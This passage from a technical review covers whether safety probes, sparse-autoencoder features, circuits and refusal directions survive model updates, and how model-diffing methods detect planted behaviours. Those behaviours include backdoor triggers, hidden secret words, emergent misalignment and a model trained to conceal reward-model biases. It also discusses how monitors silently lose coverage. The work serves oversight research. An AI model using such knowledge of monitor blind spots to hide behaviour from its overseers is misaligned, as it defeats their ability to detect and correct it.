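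The other nine cells involved updates to models that were mostly instruction-tuned already. The false-positive rate at least doubled in two and stayed within a factor of two in six. In the remaining case, the update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, it fell to about a twentieth of what it had been. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, close to the row for a shift of −1 in the table above, while the AUROC moved only from 0.978 to 0.973. This failure is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms because it won't prompt complaints from users.

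The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cells. All of these probes were still good by Duan's criteria.

Shire and Kim then asked whether the example's simple picture, in which an update slides the scores along, describes real updates. Their two-moment model uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. It replaces each old score s by

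s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores exceed T. In the example, a shift of 0.5 together with a 20% wider spread would flag 6.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.4% for the shift alone.

The researchers recorded their predictions for 63 combinations of update and layer before they had any scores for the second group of updates. The statistical model's estimate of the change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of the combinations. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the rate hardly changed in 41 of the 63. In the other 22, the model was close enough in 17, and a version with only the shift was close enough in 9. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from shifting and stretching the distribution of scores. The model needs scores from after the update, so it can explain a change but cannot forecast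 one.

A developer can turn the same idea into a test that needs no harmful prompts and no new labels. It keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and calculates

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. G estimates how many times larger the false-positive rate has become. Shire and Kim raised a warning when G was at least 2 or at most 0.5. Over 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group, the estimated-rate check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had really doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%.

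In Shire and Kim's data, counting how many of the stored prompts now scored above T worked about as well as the formula. The count caught 94% of the damaged cases and passed 89% of the rest. It depends on the ten or so prompts near the threshold, while the formula's estimate uses all the stored prompts.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

When an update only shifts all the scores by the same amount, moving the threshold by that amount corrects for it. Shire and Kim ran the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset T so that it flagged 1% of them. In all nine cells of the first group, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

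After the re-set, the probe may catch fewer harmful prompts than before. On Mistral-7B, the share it caught fell after the update from 40% to 35% in one dataset and from 71% to 63% in the other. In the other seven cells, the share stayed close to its old value or rose. The stored prompts also have to resemble the requests the service receives.

A probe that no longer ranks examples well needs retraining, and Duan's experiments suggest that this usually works. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 cells. The information was still in the activations, but the old coefficients no longer picked it out. The information can even be easier to read after an update. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truthfulness probes made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of the open model OLMo-3 than on its base version, whatever the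 number of labelled examples.

Training a new probe takes labelled prompts, so Duan tried a method that needs no labels, called label-free realignment. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new versions and uses the resulting pairs of activations to fit a matrix A that maps each new activation a as closely as possible to the old one. The frozen probe then reads A·a instead of a. Of the 216 cells in this experiment, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a cell counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. The probes for personal information did much better than that, recovering to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855 originally. Shuffling the pairs or using a random matrix made the probes worse, so a successful repair depends on matching the two versions.

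Realigning a probe does not reliably restore its false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried it on their own updates, keeping the old threshold. When they fitted A by ridge regression, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cells of each group. Allowing A only to rotate the activations worked better, but the rate still missed by that much in six of the nine cells in the first group and four in the second. These results are not evidence against Duan's repairs, because the ranking in these cells had not been damaged. But a developer who realigns a probe should still re-measure the false-positive rate and probably reset the threshold.

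### Where the studies disagree

Tsatsos (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which is that auditors can reuse probes for harmful requests, at least in the model families tested. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the instruction-tuned version and a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by its stronger model R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which even the safe ones contain alarming words, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set that Tsatsos had not used for training.

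Shire and Kim tested one of the same updates, from Llama-3.1-8B to its instruction-tuned version, and also fed both versions raw text. Their AUROC rose slightly, as Tsatsos's did, but the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold more than doubled. The two studies use "reusable" to mean different things. A probe that still ranks prompts well is a good starting point for setting a new threshold, but an alarm that keeps the old one may already be unreliable.

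Tsatsos's own data also show the problem. At the default threshold, which corresponds to even odds that a prompt is harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous when reading the base models, and 38% to 68% when reading the distilled models. Some thresholds were unreliable before any update. On the base models, when Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other set.

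A developer cannot infer that a probe or classifier still works from the angle of drift alone, or from a classifier's confidence. Tsatsos computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model, and found that it had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. If the separation between the two groups had shrunk with the cosine of the angle, a 30° rotation would have left the probe with 87% of it. The probes kept 88% to 98% of it on the distilled models, presumably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores. But when Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a drift of only about 1° in the vectors that a safety classifier reads, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. None of the studies of real updates found a general collapse of that kind.

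The disagreement over the ranking itself is harder to resolve. Duan found big drops in nearly half of the cells with fine-tuned models, while Shire and Kim found none in their 18. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model with adapters themselves, their median AUROC change was about −0.009, against Duan's −0.037, and they could not explain the difference. Several differences in method might matter. Duan read the activation at the last token of each prompt, trained on at most 700 examples and reported six fixed layers. Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens, trained on 3,200 examples and chose the layer where the probe worked best. When they read only the last position in a side test (which also led them to choose new layers), one update that had left the AUROC intact lowered it by 0.048. This suggests that a probe that averages over many tokens at a well-chosen layer may hold up better after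 an update, though nobody has yet tested this directly.

The studies also suggest that turning a base model into a chat model harms probes more than later releases do. In Shire and Kim's results, the first step of OLMo-2's instruction training multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, and each of the next two by less than 1.1. *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper that appeared on the review site OpenReview in October 2026, found a similar pattern, according to Shire and Kim. It tested probes across successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. By their account, rankings survived but thresholds drifted, and updates to a model that was already post-trained moved the thresholds less than updates to the base model. Re-setting the threshold restored the rate only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those used to validate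 the old threshold.

This would be good news for most customers, who start from a chat model. But Shire and Kim caution that they cannot separate the effect of the kind of update from that of the prompt format. They gave base models and their successors raw text, and gave the later chat models text in each model's own conversation format. The first OLMo-2 step changed the format as well as the weights. Both of Duan's models were instruction-tuned from the start, and fine-tuning still damaged their probes.

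The content of the training data also matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to be safe. The safety data moved the probe's false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target as the general instructions did, measured on a logarithmic scale. The error was already at its largest after 25 training steps, so keeping the update short did not help. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They ran each fine-tune only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but updates meant to make a model safer may be among the most likely to disrupt its monitor.

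### What small open models can show about frontier systems

All of these models are small. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and Shire and Kim's had at most 9 billion. But a shift in the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged in a model of any size, so a frontier developer who checks only the AUROC after an update could make the same mistake. These experiments cannot show whether the developer's false-positive rate would double in most updates or in hardly any.

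There are some hints that probes would transfer no worse on larger models. Tsatsos's probes on a 32-billion-parameter model transferred about as well as those on smaller models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, probes trained on a million labels had an error of 0.111 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 and 0.072 on the 32-billion-parameter one. But these probes were newly trained for each model, so the lower error doesn't show that their coefficients would fit the next version.

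The updates frontier developers make may differ from the ones tested more in kind than in size. Frontier developers use reinforcement learning heavily, but Tsatsos left out reinforcement learning because the available open checkpoints had barely changed from their base models. Some new releases are also different networks. Shire and Kim could not include the step from Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 because the two models' activations differ in length, so the old list of coefficients does not fit. In that case the developer cannot re-set the old probe and has to train a new one.

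A frontier developer should be able to check easily whether a probe still works, because it has the weights and can run 1,000 stored prompts through each new version before release. An outside auditor without access to the new version's activations cannot even count the probe's false alarms.

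## Whether features, circuits and steering vectors carry over to a new version

A probe produces one score for one property. Researchers trying to explain how a model works produce more detailed findings, which take more work to obtain and to redo. They use a sparse autoencoder, the tool that led OpenAI's researchers to the "toxic persona", to build a dictionary of thousands or millions of features. They also search for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task, and for steering vectors, which are directions they add to activations to push a model's behaviour one way.

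Like a probe, these tools usually keep running after an update, whether or not the findings are still true. An autoencoder trained on the old version accepts any activation of the right length and returns a list of features. Suppose researchers labelled feature 4,071 "legal disclaimers" because it was active on such texts in the old version. It will probably be active on some texts in the new version, and the software will print the same label. Someone has to read those texts to know whether they are still disclaimers, and switch the feature off to know whether the model still uses it to write disclaimers.

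### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that findings last. It studies how the open model Llama-7B keeps track of objects in boxes. A typical text lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". To find the attention heads (components that copy information from one position in a text to another) that mattered most to the answer, the researchers swapped in activations from a scrambled version of the text, one path at a time, and noted which swaps impaired the answer most.

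The resulting circuit had 72 heads. To test it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output and measured the model's accuracy. They then repeated the test with the same 72 heads on three fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
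| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with an adapter | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less, so the circuit clearly survived. But arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the old circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of those points. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models again, they found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. The original heads still tracked the boxes after the update, but they were no longer the only ones that did.

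*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason for the continuity. The researchers trained small models to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b in strings that always had one more b than a. The easiest solution was to keep counting a and add one. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting, so fine-tuning had mostly put a thin "wrapper" around the old ability. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, could change the underlying computation.

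They found something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one of these models to stop writing plot twists, and its rate fell to 12%, the same as a control model whose original training had included no twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model wrote them 56% of the time and the control 31%. Because an ability can persist in this way, an inspector may conclude that safety training has removed a dangerous ability when it has only suppressed it, and a customer's unrelated fine-tune could then accidentally restore it.

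*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found more change when it compared the strongest 5% of connections before and after fine-tuning. Most of the added and deleted connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers barely changed. Explanations of a model's early layers may therefore stay valid longer than explanations of its later layers.

Even if the old and new circuits overlapped perfectly, they might behave differently, because the weights inside the shared components may have changed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) makes this point about a training method that concentrates a behaviour in fewer components. The circuit the researchers identified in the original model contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's connections, compared with 8% for a random set of the same size. They still had to compare the condensed circuit's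 answers with the original model's, and these matched on a median of 96.5% of test examples.

### Dictionaries of features

In 2024 a group of interpretability researchers tested whether an autoencoder trained on a base model also works on the chat version. They replaced the chat model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. For Mistral-7B the prediction error (loss) was 1.70 without any replacement, 1.78 with an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself, and 1.80 with the base model's autoencoder. Setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37. The base model's autoencoder therefore recovered

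(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) ≈ 99%

of the loss, almost exactly as much as the chat model's own. The transfer worked for a small Qwen model too. It would save a lot of work if it held generally, because training a dictionary from scratch is expensive.

The transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B. The base model's autoencoder raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, while the chat model's own autoencoder raised it only to 3.19. Chat tuning had changed this model's weights more than usual. The good results for Mistral also leave out the fewer than 1% of activations that were exceptionally large, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Including them made the average squared error of the reconstruction more than 500 times higher. Training the old autoencoder on 5 million more tokens made it nearly as good as a new one trained on 800 million.

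The loss measure is also easy to do well on. On Mistral's chat model, the borrowed autoencoder explained 61% of the variation in the activations and the native one 69%, although both scored 99% on loss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with some parts frozen during training matched fully trained ones on loss but explained much less of the variation. If an autoencoder that has barely learned any features can pass the loss test, passing it after an update does not show that the features still mean what they did.

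*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared a model's features before and after fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, with at most 2,000 examples each, and computed the feature values with the autoencoder that Google had published for the original model. The direction of the activations hardly changed, but the feature values changed more, especially in the later layer. After training on a logical-inference task, the activations' cosine similarity to the originals was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22, while the similarity between the lists of feature values was 0.874 and 0.557.

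Both measurements can be right. Two activations of length 100 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by a vector of length 100 × √(2 × 0.04) ≈ 28. This autoencoder sets a feature to zero when its score falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and the score was 12, a shift of just 3 of those 28 units against the feature's direction sets it to zero. Enough such switches can change the list a great deal. Part of the fall may therefore reflect the autoencoder's sensitivity to activations it never trained on, rather than a change in how the model reasons.

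Chopra reports that fine-tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task. After the inference training, which involved no code, four of the ten sampled features that had switched on or off at layer 22 were for computer code. The sample is small, so this result is best treated as a lead to follow up. Other researchers have found concepts that seem to exist only after chat tuning, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the comparison tool can create this appearance.

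A developer can also train a new version to keep the old one's features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model that matches images with text, with a penalty for adding or removing features. The autoencoder from before fine-tuning still explained at least three quarters of the variation in the tuned model. Fine-tuning mostly changed how strongly the model used each feature, for instance strengthening "pirate ship" and weakening "schooner".

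### Feature damage from quantisation

Quantisation left the rankings of probes almost intact, so one might expect it to spare features as well. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested this on two open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan rounded the weights to between 8 and 4 bits, ran the same texts through the rounded and original models, and read both with the same autoencoder. For each feature, Duan then calculated the correlation between its values in the two models, token by token. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "damaged" if it was below 0.5, and was "degraded" in between. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a fall is an improvement. The results for Gemma were:

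| Bits | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

A developer who checked only perplexity would have judged the 7-bit model better than the original, although nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. At 6 bits, perplexity rose 4.0% by one calculation but fell 3.5% by another, so small changes in perplexity are weak evidence that a model has improved or worsened.

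The survival rate depends on the cutoff. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features survived with a cutoff of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. The values of most lost features still rose and fell roughly as before. This may explain why probes hold up better, since a probe only has to separate two groups of texts, not match the old model at every token. Duan simulated the simplest kind of rounding, and developers often use methods that limit the error more carefully, so more features may survive in real quantised models.

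Features with higher peak values in the original model were more likely to survive rounding. Among Gemma's features at 6 bits, survival rose from 5% in the quarter with the lowest peak values to 92% in the quarter with the highest. An inspector could therefore use the original model to predict which findings are least likely to survive.

Duan did not test whether the blurring affects what the model does. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes a way to test this in models that store their activations with fewer bits. The researchers set chosen features to zero, or restored them to their full-precision values, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If restoring a feature brings back lost performance, damage to that feature contributed to the loss. The method can diagnose the damage but not repair the model, because the restored values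 have to come from the original model.

### Steering and refusal directions

Chat models have a direction in their activations that controls refusal. Researchers find it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing it stops the model refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that the activations of the corresponding base models express this direction in much the same way, so safety training seems to use a direction that already existed. The direction therefore carries over between the two versions, but the finding that it controls refusal applies to the chat model, since the base model hasn't been trained to refuse.

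Steering vectors can also carry over between versions. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) found that vectors computed on instruction-tuned models steered their base models, sometimes better than the base models' own vectors did. This is transfer from a newer version to an older one, but an inspector needs old vectors to work on a newer model.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested that case. They took the refusal direction r of a chat model and built it into the weights W of a fine-tuned version,

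W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·W,

which strengthens the part of each output that lies along r by an amount that α sets. On a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-chat, they ran an attack that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. It succeeded 31% of the time on the unmodified fine-tune. After they added the original model's direction at the layer where refusal was now strongest, it succeeded 4% of the time. At the layer where they had found the direction in the original model, the same direction only lowered the rate to 20%. The fine-tune's own direction, at the new layer, lowered it to 25%.

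So the direction had carried over, but the best layer for applying it had changed. An inspector who repeated the old intervention would have gained less than half of the benefit and might have concluded that the direction no longer worked well. The intervention also did not help in every test. When the prompt used the usual chat format, the success rate of another attack, which changes how the model picks its words, rose slightly from 1.4% to 2.8%. The comparison of layers comes from only this one fine-tune.

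Adding a direction shows only that the new model still responds to it. To show that the model relies on the direction, researchers have to remove it and see whether the refusals stop. Removal can also have unexpected effects. When Li and colleagues removed a misalignment direction taken from a different fine-tune, their Olmo model became more misaligned.

### How to re-test a finding, and on which updates

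For each kind of finding there is a quick check that can reveal a failure, and a slower one that tests the claim itself.

| Finding about the old version | Quick check on the new version | Test of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A feature stands for a concept | Measure the autoencoder's reconstruction error, including on unusually large activations | Read the texts that now activate the feature; set it to zero and see whether the behaviour changes |
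| A circuit carries out a task | Average out every other component and measure accuracy | Search for the circuit again and look for new components |
| A direction controls a behaviour | Add it at the old layer | Add and remove it at several layers, and compare it with a newly computed direction |

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) gives an example of the test in the first row. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that a small group of features had shifted most. They set those features to zero in stages, measured accuracy on maths problems, and concluded that the features were tied to mathematical reasoning.

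The updates in these experiments were mostly chat tuning of a base model or short fine-tunes on narrow data, often with adapters. The models were also small, mostly with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Long runs of reinforcement learning, which developers use to make reasoning models, are nearly untested, and none of the experiments above isolates their effect. Some work has looked at new models with a different layout. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a linear map to carry a dictionary from a small model to a larger one, so a new layout does not always require starting from scratch.

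Repeated updates have also had little study. *From Weights to Features* (2026) trains adapters on a series of tasks and measures how far each feature has drifted from its value in the original model, so that it can limit the drift. Without such limits, the losses could add up. If each update spoiled a random 3% of a dictionary's features, about a quarter would be spoiled after ten updates. But the damage may not be random. Duan found that deleting small weights and rounding weights harmed largely the same features, with an overlap of 79% to 86%. If successive fine-tunes also damaged the same weak features, most of a dictionary might last through many updates while a few features became useless early on.

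## Comparing two versions of a model to find what changed

Re-testing every feature, circuit and direction after an update can take as much work as the first inspection did. Researchers use model diffing to try to avoid most of that work by studying only the differences between the two versions. Suppose a developer spent three months inspecting a model and then fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples. If the inspection was thorough, any new danger should come from the fine-tuning, and a list of the changes might be short enough for one person to check in a day.

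This saves work only if the comparison finds every important change and the first inspection missed nothing important. Researchers have mostly tested the first condition. They plant a known behaviour in a model and check whether comparing it with the original reveals that behaviour. In some test models, fine-tuning on invented documents has implanted a false fact, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Others give hints about a secret word without revealing it, express a love of cats after training on number sequences, or show emergent misalignment.

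### One dictionary for both versions

If a developer trained one sparse autoencoder on the old version and another on the new one, the two dictionaries of features would not match. Feature 12 in one might correspond to feature 907 in the other, or to nothing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder, which can learn a single dictionary for two models.

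Researchers run the same texts through both versions and collect a pair of activations, a_old and a_new, for each token. The crosscoder turns each pair into one list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. Each feature i has a direction for the old version, d_i(old), and another for the new one, d_i(new). In the original design, training minimises

L = ‖a_old − Σ f_i·d_i(old)‖² + ‖a_new − Σ f_i·d_i(new)‖² + λ·Σ f_i·(‖d_i(old)‖ + ‖d_i(new)‖).

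The first two terms measure how badly the dictionary reconstructs the two activations. The third penalizes each active feature in proportion to the lengths of its directions, which keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Researchers then look for features that belong to only one version by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

R_i = ‖d_i(new)‖ / (‖d_i(old)‖ + ‖d_i(new)‖).

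A value near 0.5 means both versions use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 suggests only the new version has it. The inspector reads the texts that most strongly activate the features near 1, and adds or subtracts their directions to see what the features do.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that the third term can make a shared feature look exclusive to one version. Suppose a feature is either off or on with strength 1, and it moves the new version's activations by 10 and the old version's by 3. For a true length c, the crosscoder picks the length d that minimises (c − d)² + λd, which is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 8, the lengths come out as 6 and 0, so R is 1 and the feature seems to exist only in the new version, although the true value of R is 10/13, or about 0.77. A crosscoder can also make a feature look new by describing one concept with that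 single feature in the new version and a mixture of others in the old one.

They corrected this by removing the penalty on length. The revised crosscoder uses a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values in each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. In the example, the lengths would then stay at 10 and 3. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that false positives may persist, because fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction and dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating every apparently exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs further tests. Some may be hard to test, because Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active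 on many texts and to mix several meanings.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed taking an autoencoder trained on the original model, continuing its training in stages, and tracking how its features change. According to Barez and colleagues, the autoencoder trains first on the original model's activations on the fine-tuning data, then on the new model's activations on ordinary data, and finally on the new model's activations on the fine-tuning data. A feature that appears only at the last stage probably came from the fine-tuning. A feature that changes earlier may reflect only the unfamiliar text or only the new weights.

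The stages require the fine-tuning data, which a provider hosting customers' training jobs has but an outside auditor usually lacks. *Replication Crosscoder-Based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated the method on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, which the researchers had trained to change its behaviour when a secret trigger appeared. Training and all the experiments took under an hour on one consumer graphics card, so the method is quick to try at this scale, but the model is hundreds of times smaller than the models people use as assistants.

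BatchTopK brings a problem of its own when the update is narrow. Each batch of tokens has a limited number of active features, and the crosscoder spends them where they reduce the reconstruction error most. Features that both versions use all the time win those places, while a rare change that matters only when someone asks about medicine does not. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that the versions do not share, and gave these features their own, smaller activity budget. They also added a term to the loss,

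‖(a_new − a_old) − Σ f_i·(d_i(new) − d_i(old))‖²,

where the sum runs only over the reserved features. The dictionary therefore has to explain the difference between the activations, and shared features cannot absorb it. Finally, they had the old version answer 100,000 prompts and the new version answer another 100,000, and ran both models on all of these answers. The answers vary most where the update changed behaviour, so they amplify a signal that is faint in ordinary text.

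They tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they took the three reserved features with the most one-sided length ratios, added and subtracted them while the model wrote, and read the texts that activated them. In all ten, at least one feature controlled the planted behaviour or clearly corresponded to it. An earlier crosscoder that also set aside some features as shared succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. Adding the feature found for the cake model made even the original model agree that bakers preheat to 450°F.

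Other successes were weaker. In the model that hid the word "gold", adding the features produced riddles and evasions but never the word itself. Kassem and colleagues found the word by reading the texts that activated one of the features. Steering the cat-loving model had little effect unless they asked about its favourite animal.

The paper also reports a control that compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the ratios stayed within about 0.01 of 0.5, and no feature passed the steering tests. This shows that the method does not find differences where there are none. A harder control would compare a model before and after a harmless update, because a developer who compares every release needs to know how often such updates produce an alarming feature. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 0%, but that figure is the share of test models on which the method found nothing useful,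 so it is a miss rate.

### Reading the difference directly

Kassem's group used about 200 million tokens to train a crosscoder for each pair of models. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that subtraction can be enough to find what changed when the fine-tuning is narrow. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They run both versions on the first five tokens of each text, subtract the old activations from the new ones at a middle layer, and average over all the texts to get one difference vector δ for each of the five positions.

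There are two ways to read δ. One is to insert it into the model at the end of a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and see which words it is likely to produce next. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". The other is to add a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, using the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with δ added this way, the cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee".

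The method works on unrelated text because every training example was about the same thing. A model trained only on documents about cakes can lower its error by favouring cakes whatever the input. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the component of the new version's activations along δ with the old version's values. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models but improved on ordinary text in two of them, which suggests that the bias towards the training topic is a form of overfitting.

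To measure whether the readings help an auditor, they gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to both versions. The agent had to describe what the fine-tuning was for, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5 against the truth. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details. The agent without the readings saw ordinary answers from both models instead. The results cover 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

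| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Difference readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that had the readings but could not question the models did much better than the one that could question both models fifty times. But even the best agent gave a detailed account of fewer than a third of the test models. The readings alone reliably revealed the bad data or odd behaviour in three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

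Kassem and colleagues compared their crosscoder's results with these. They gave a grader the texts and steered answers for each feature and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The scores were similar for false facts and emergent misalignment, perfect for both methods on the hidden word, and higher for the Activation Difference Lens on the cat-loving model. The comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the Lens agent could ask questions and Kassem and colleagues used the best published score for each task.

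Both methods depend on the texts that the auditor runs through the models. If a model misbehaves only when it reads a secret phrase, 10,000 random web pages are unlikely to contain the phrase. In 2025 Ziqian Zhong and Aditi Raghunathan proposed starting from the weights, which needs no text. A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits the weight difference in a given layer into a sum of rank-one parts,

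Δ = σ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂·v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered by size. Each part pushes the output along u when an activation extends along v, as in the earlier example of a refusal that flipped. Zhong and Raghunathan treat the largest parts as clues to what the model learned. The developer can monitor the deployed model and flag activations that line up unusually closely with those directions, even without knowing what text will cause this.

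A rank-8 adapter has at most eight such parts per weight matrix, so a person could study all of them. After full fine-tuning, the change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have 4,096 parts. Sorting them by size helps only if the dangerous change is among the largest, and in the refusal example a small change was enough. A long, varied update could also spread one behaviour over many parts, none of which stands out.

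### Comparing what the two versions write

Other methods compare only the outputs of the two versions. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns these scores into probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the old version's logits from the new version's. By default, it does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position. It then keeps the tokens that appear most often across these 30,000 lists. A model that learned about cakes will give "cake" a slightly higher score in a text about football, even if it would never write the word there.

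They tested the method on a copy of an auditing game designed by researchers at Anthropic. The model had learned 52 false claims about what earns a high score from reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. It had then received more training to hide this. One claim was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. In earlier games with hidden biases of this kind, some teams of human auditors failed even after tens of hours of work.

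On a version of the game built on Llama 3.3 70B, Diff Mining listed tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims in a single pass. The tokens included "chocolate", "atomic" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the claims was about. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems pointed to a claim about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor would therefore want to repeat the analysis with several kinds of text.

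The result is a weaker test of auditing, because Kocher and colleagues had the list of claims and could match the tokens to it. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" near the top of the tokens would know only that something about chocolate had changed, and would have to ask the model for recipes to find out what. The tokens would still give the auditor somewhere to start.

If an update taught several things at once, the tokens for all of them end up on one list. The researchers also tried grouping tokens that rose together, using non-negative matrix factorisation. On a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, the method produced one group about baking, one mostly about programming and one consisting almost entirely of capital letters. The capitals came from headings in the invented training documents, so a group can reflect the formatting of the data as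 well as what the model learned.

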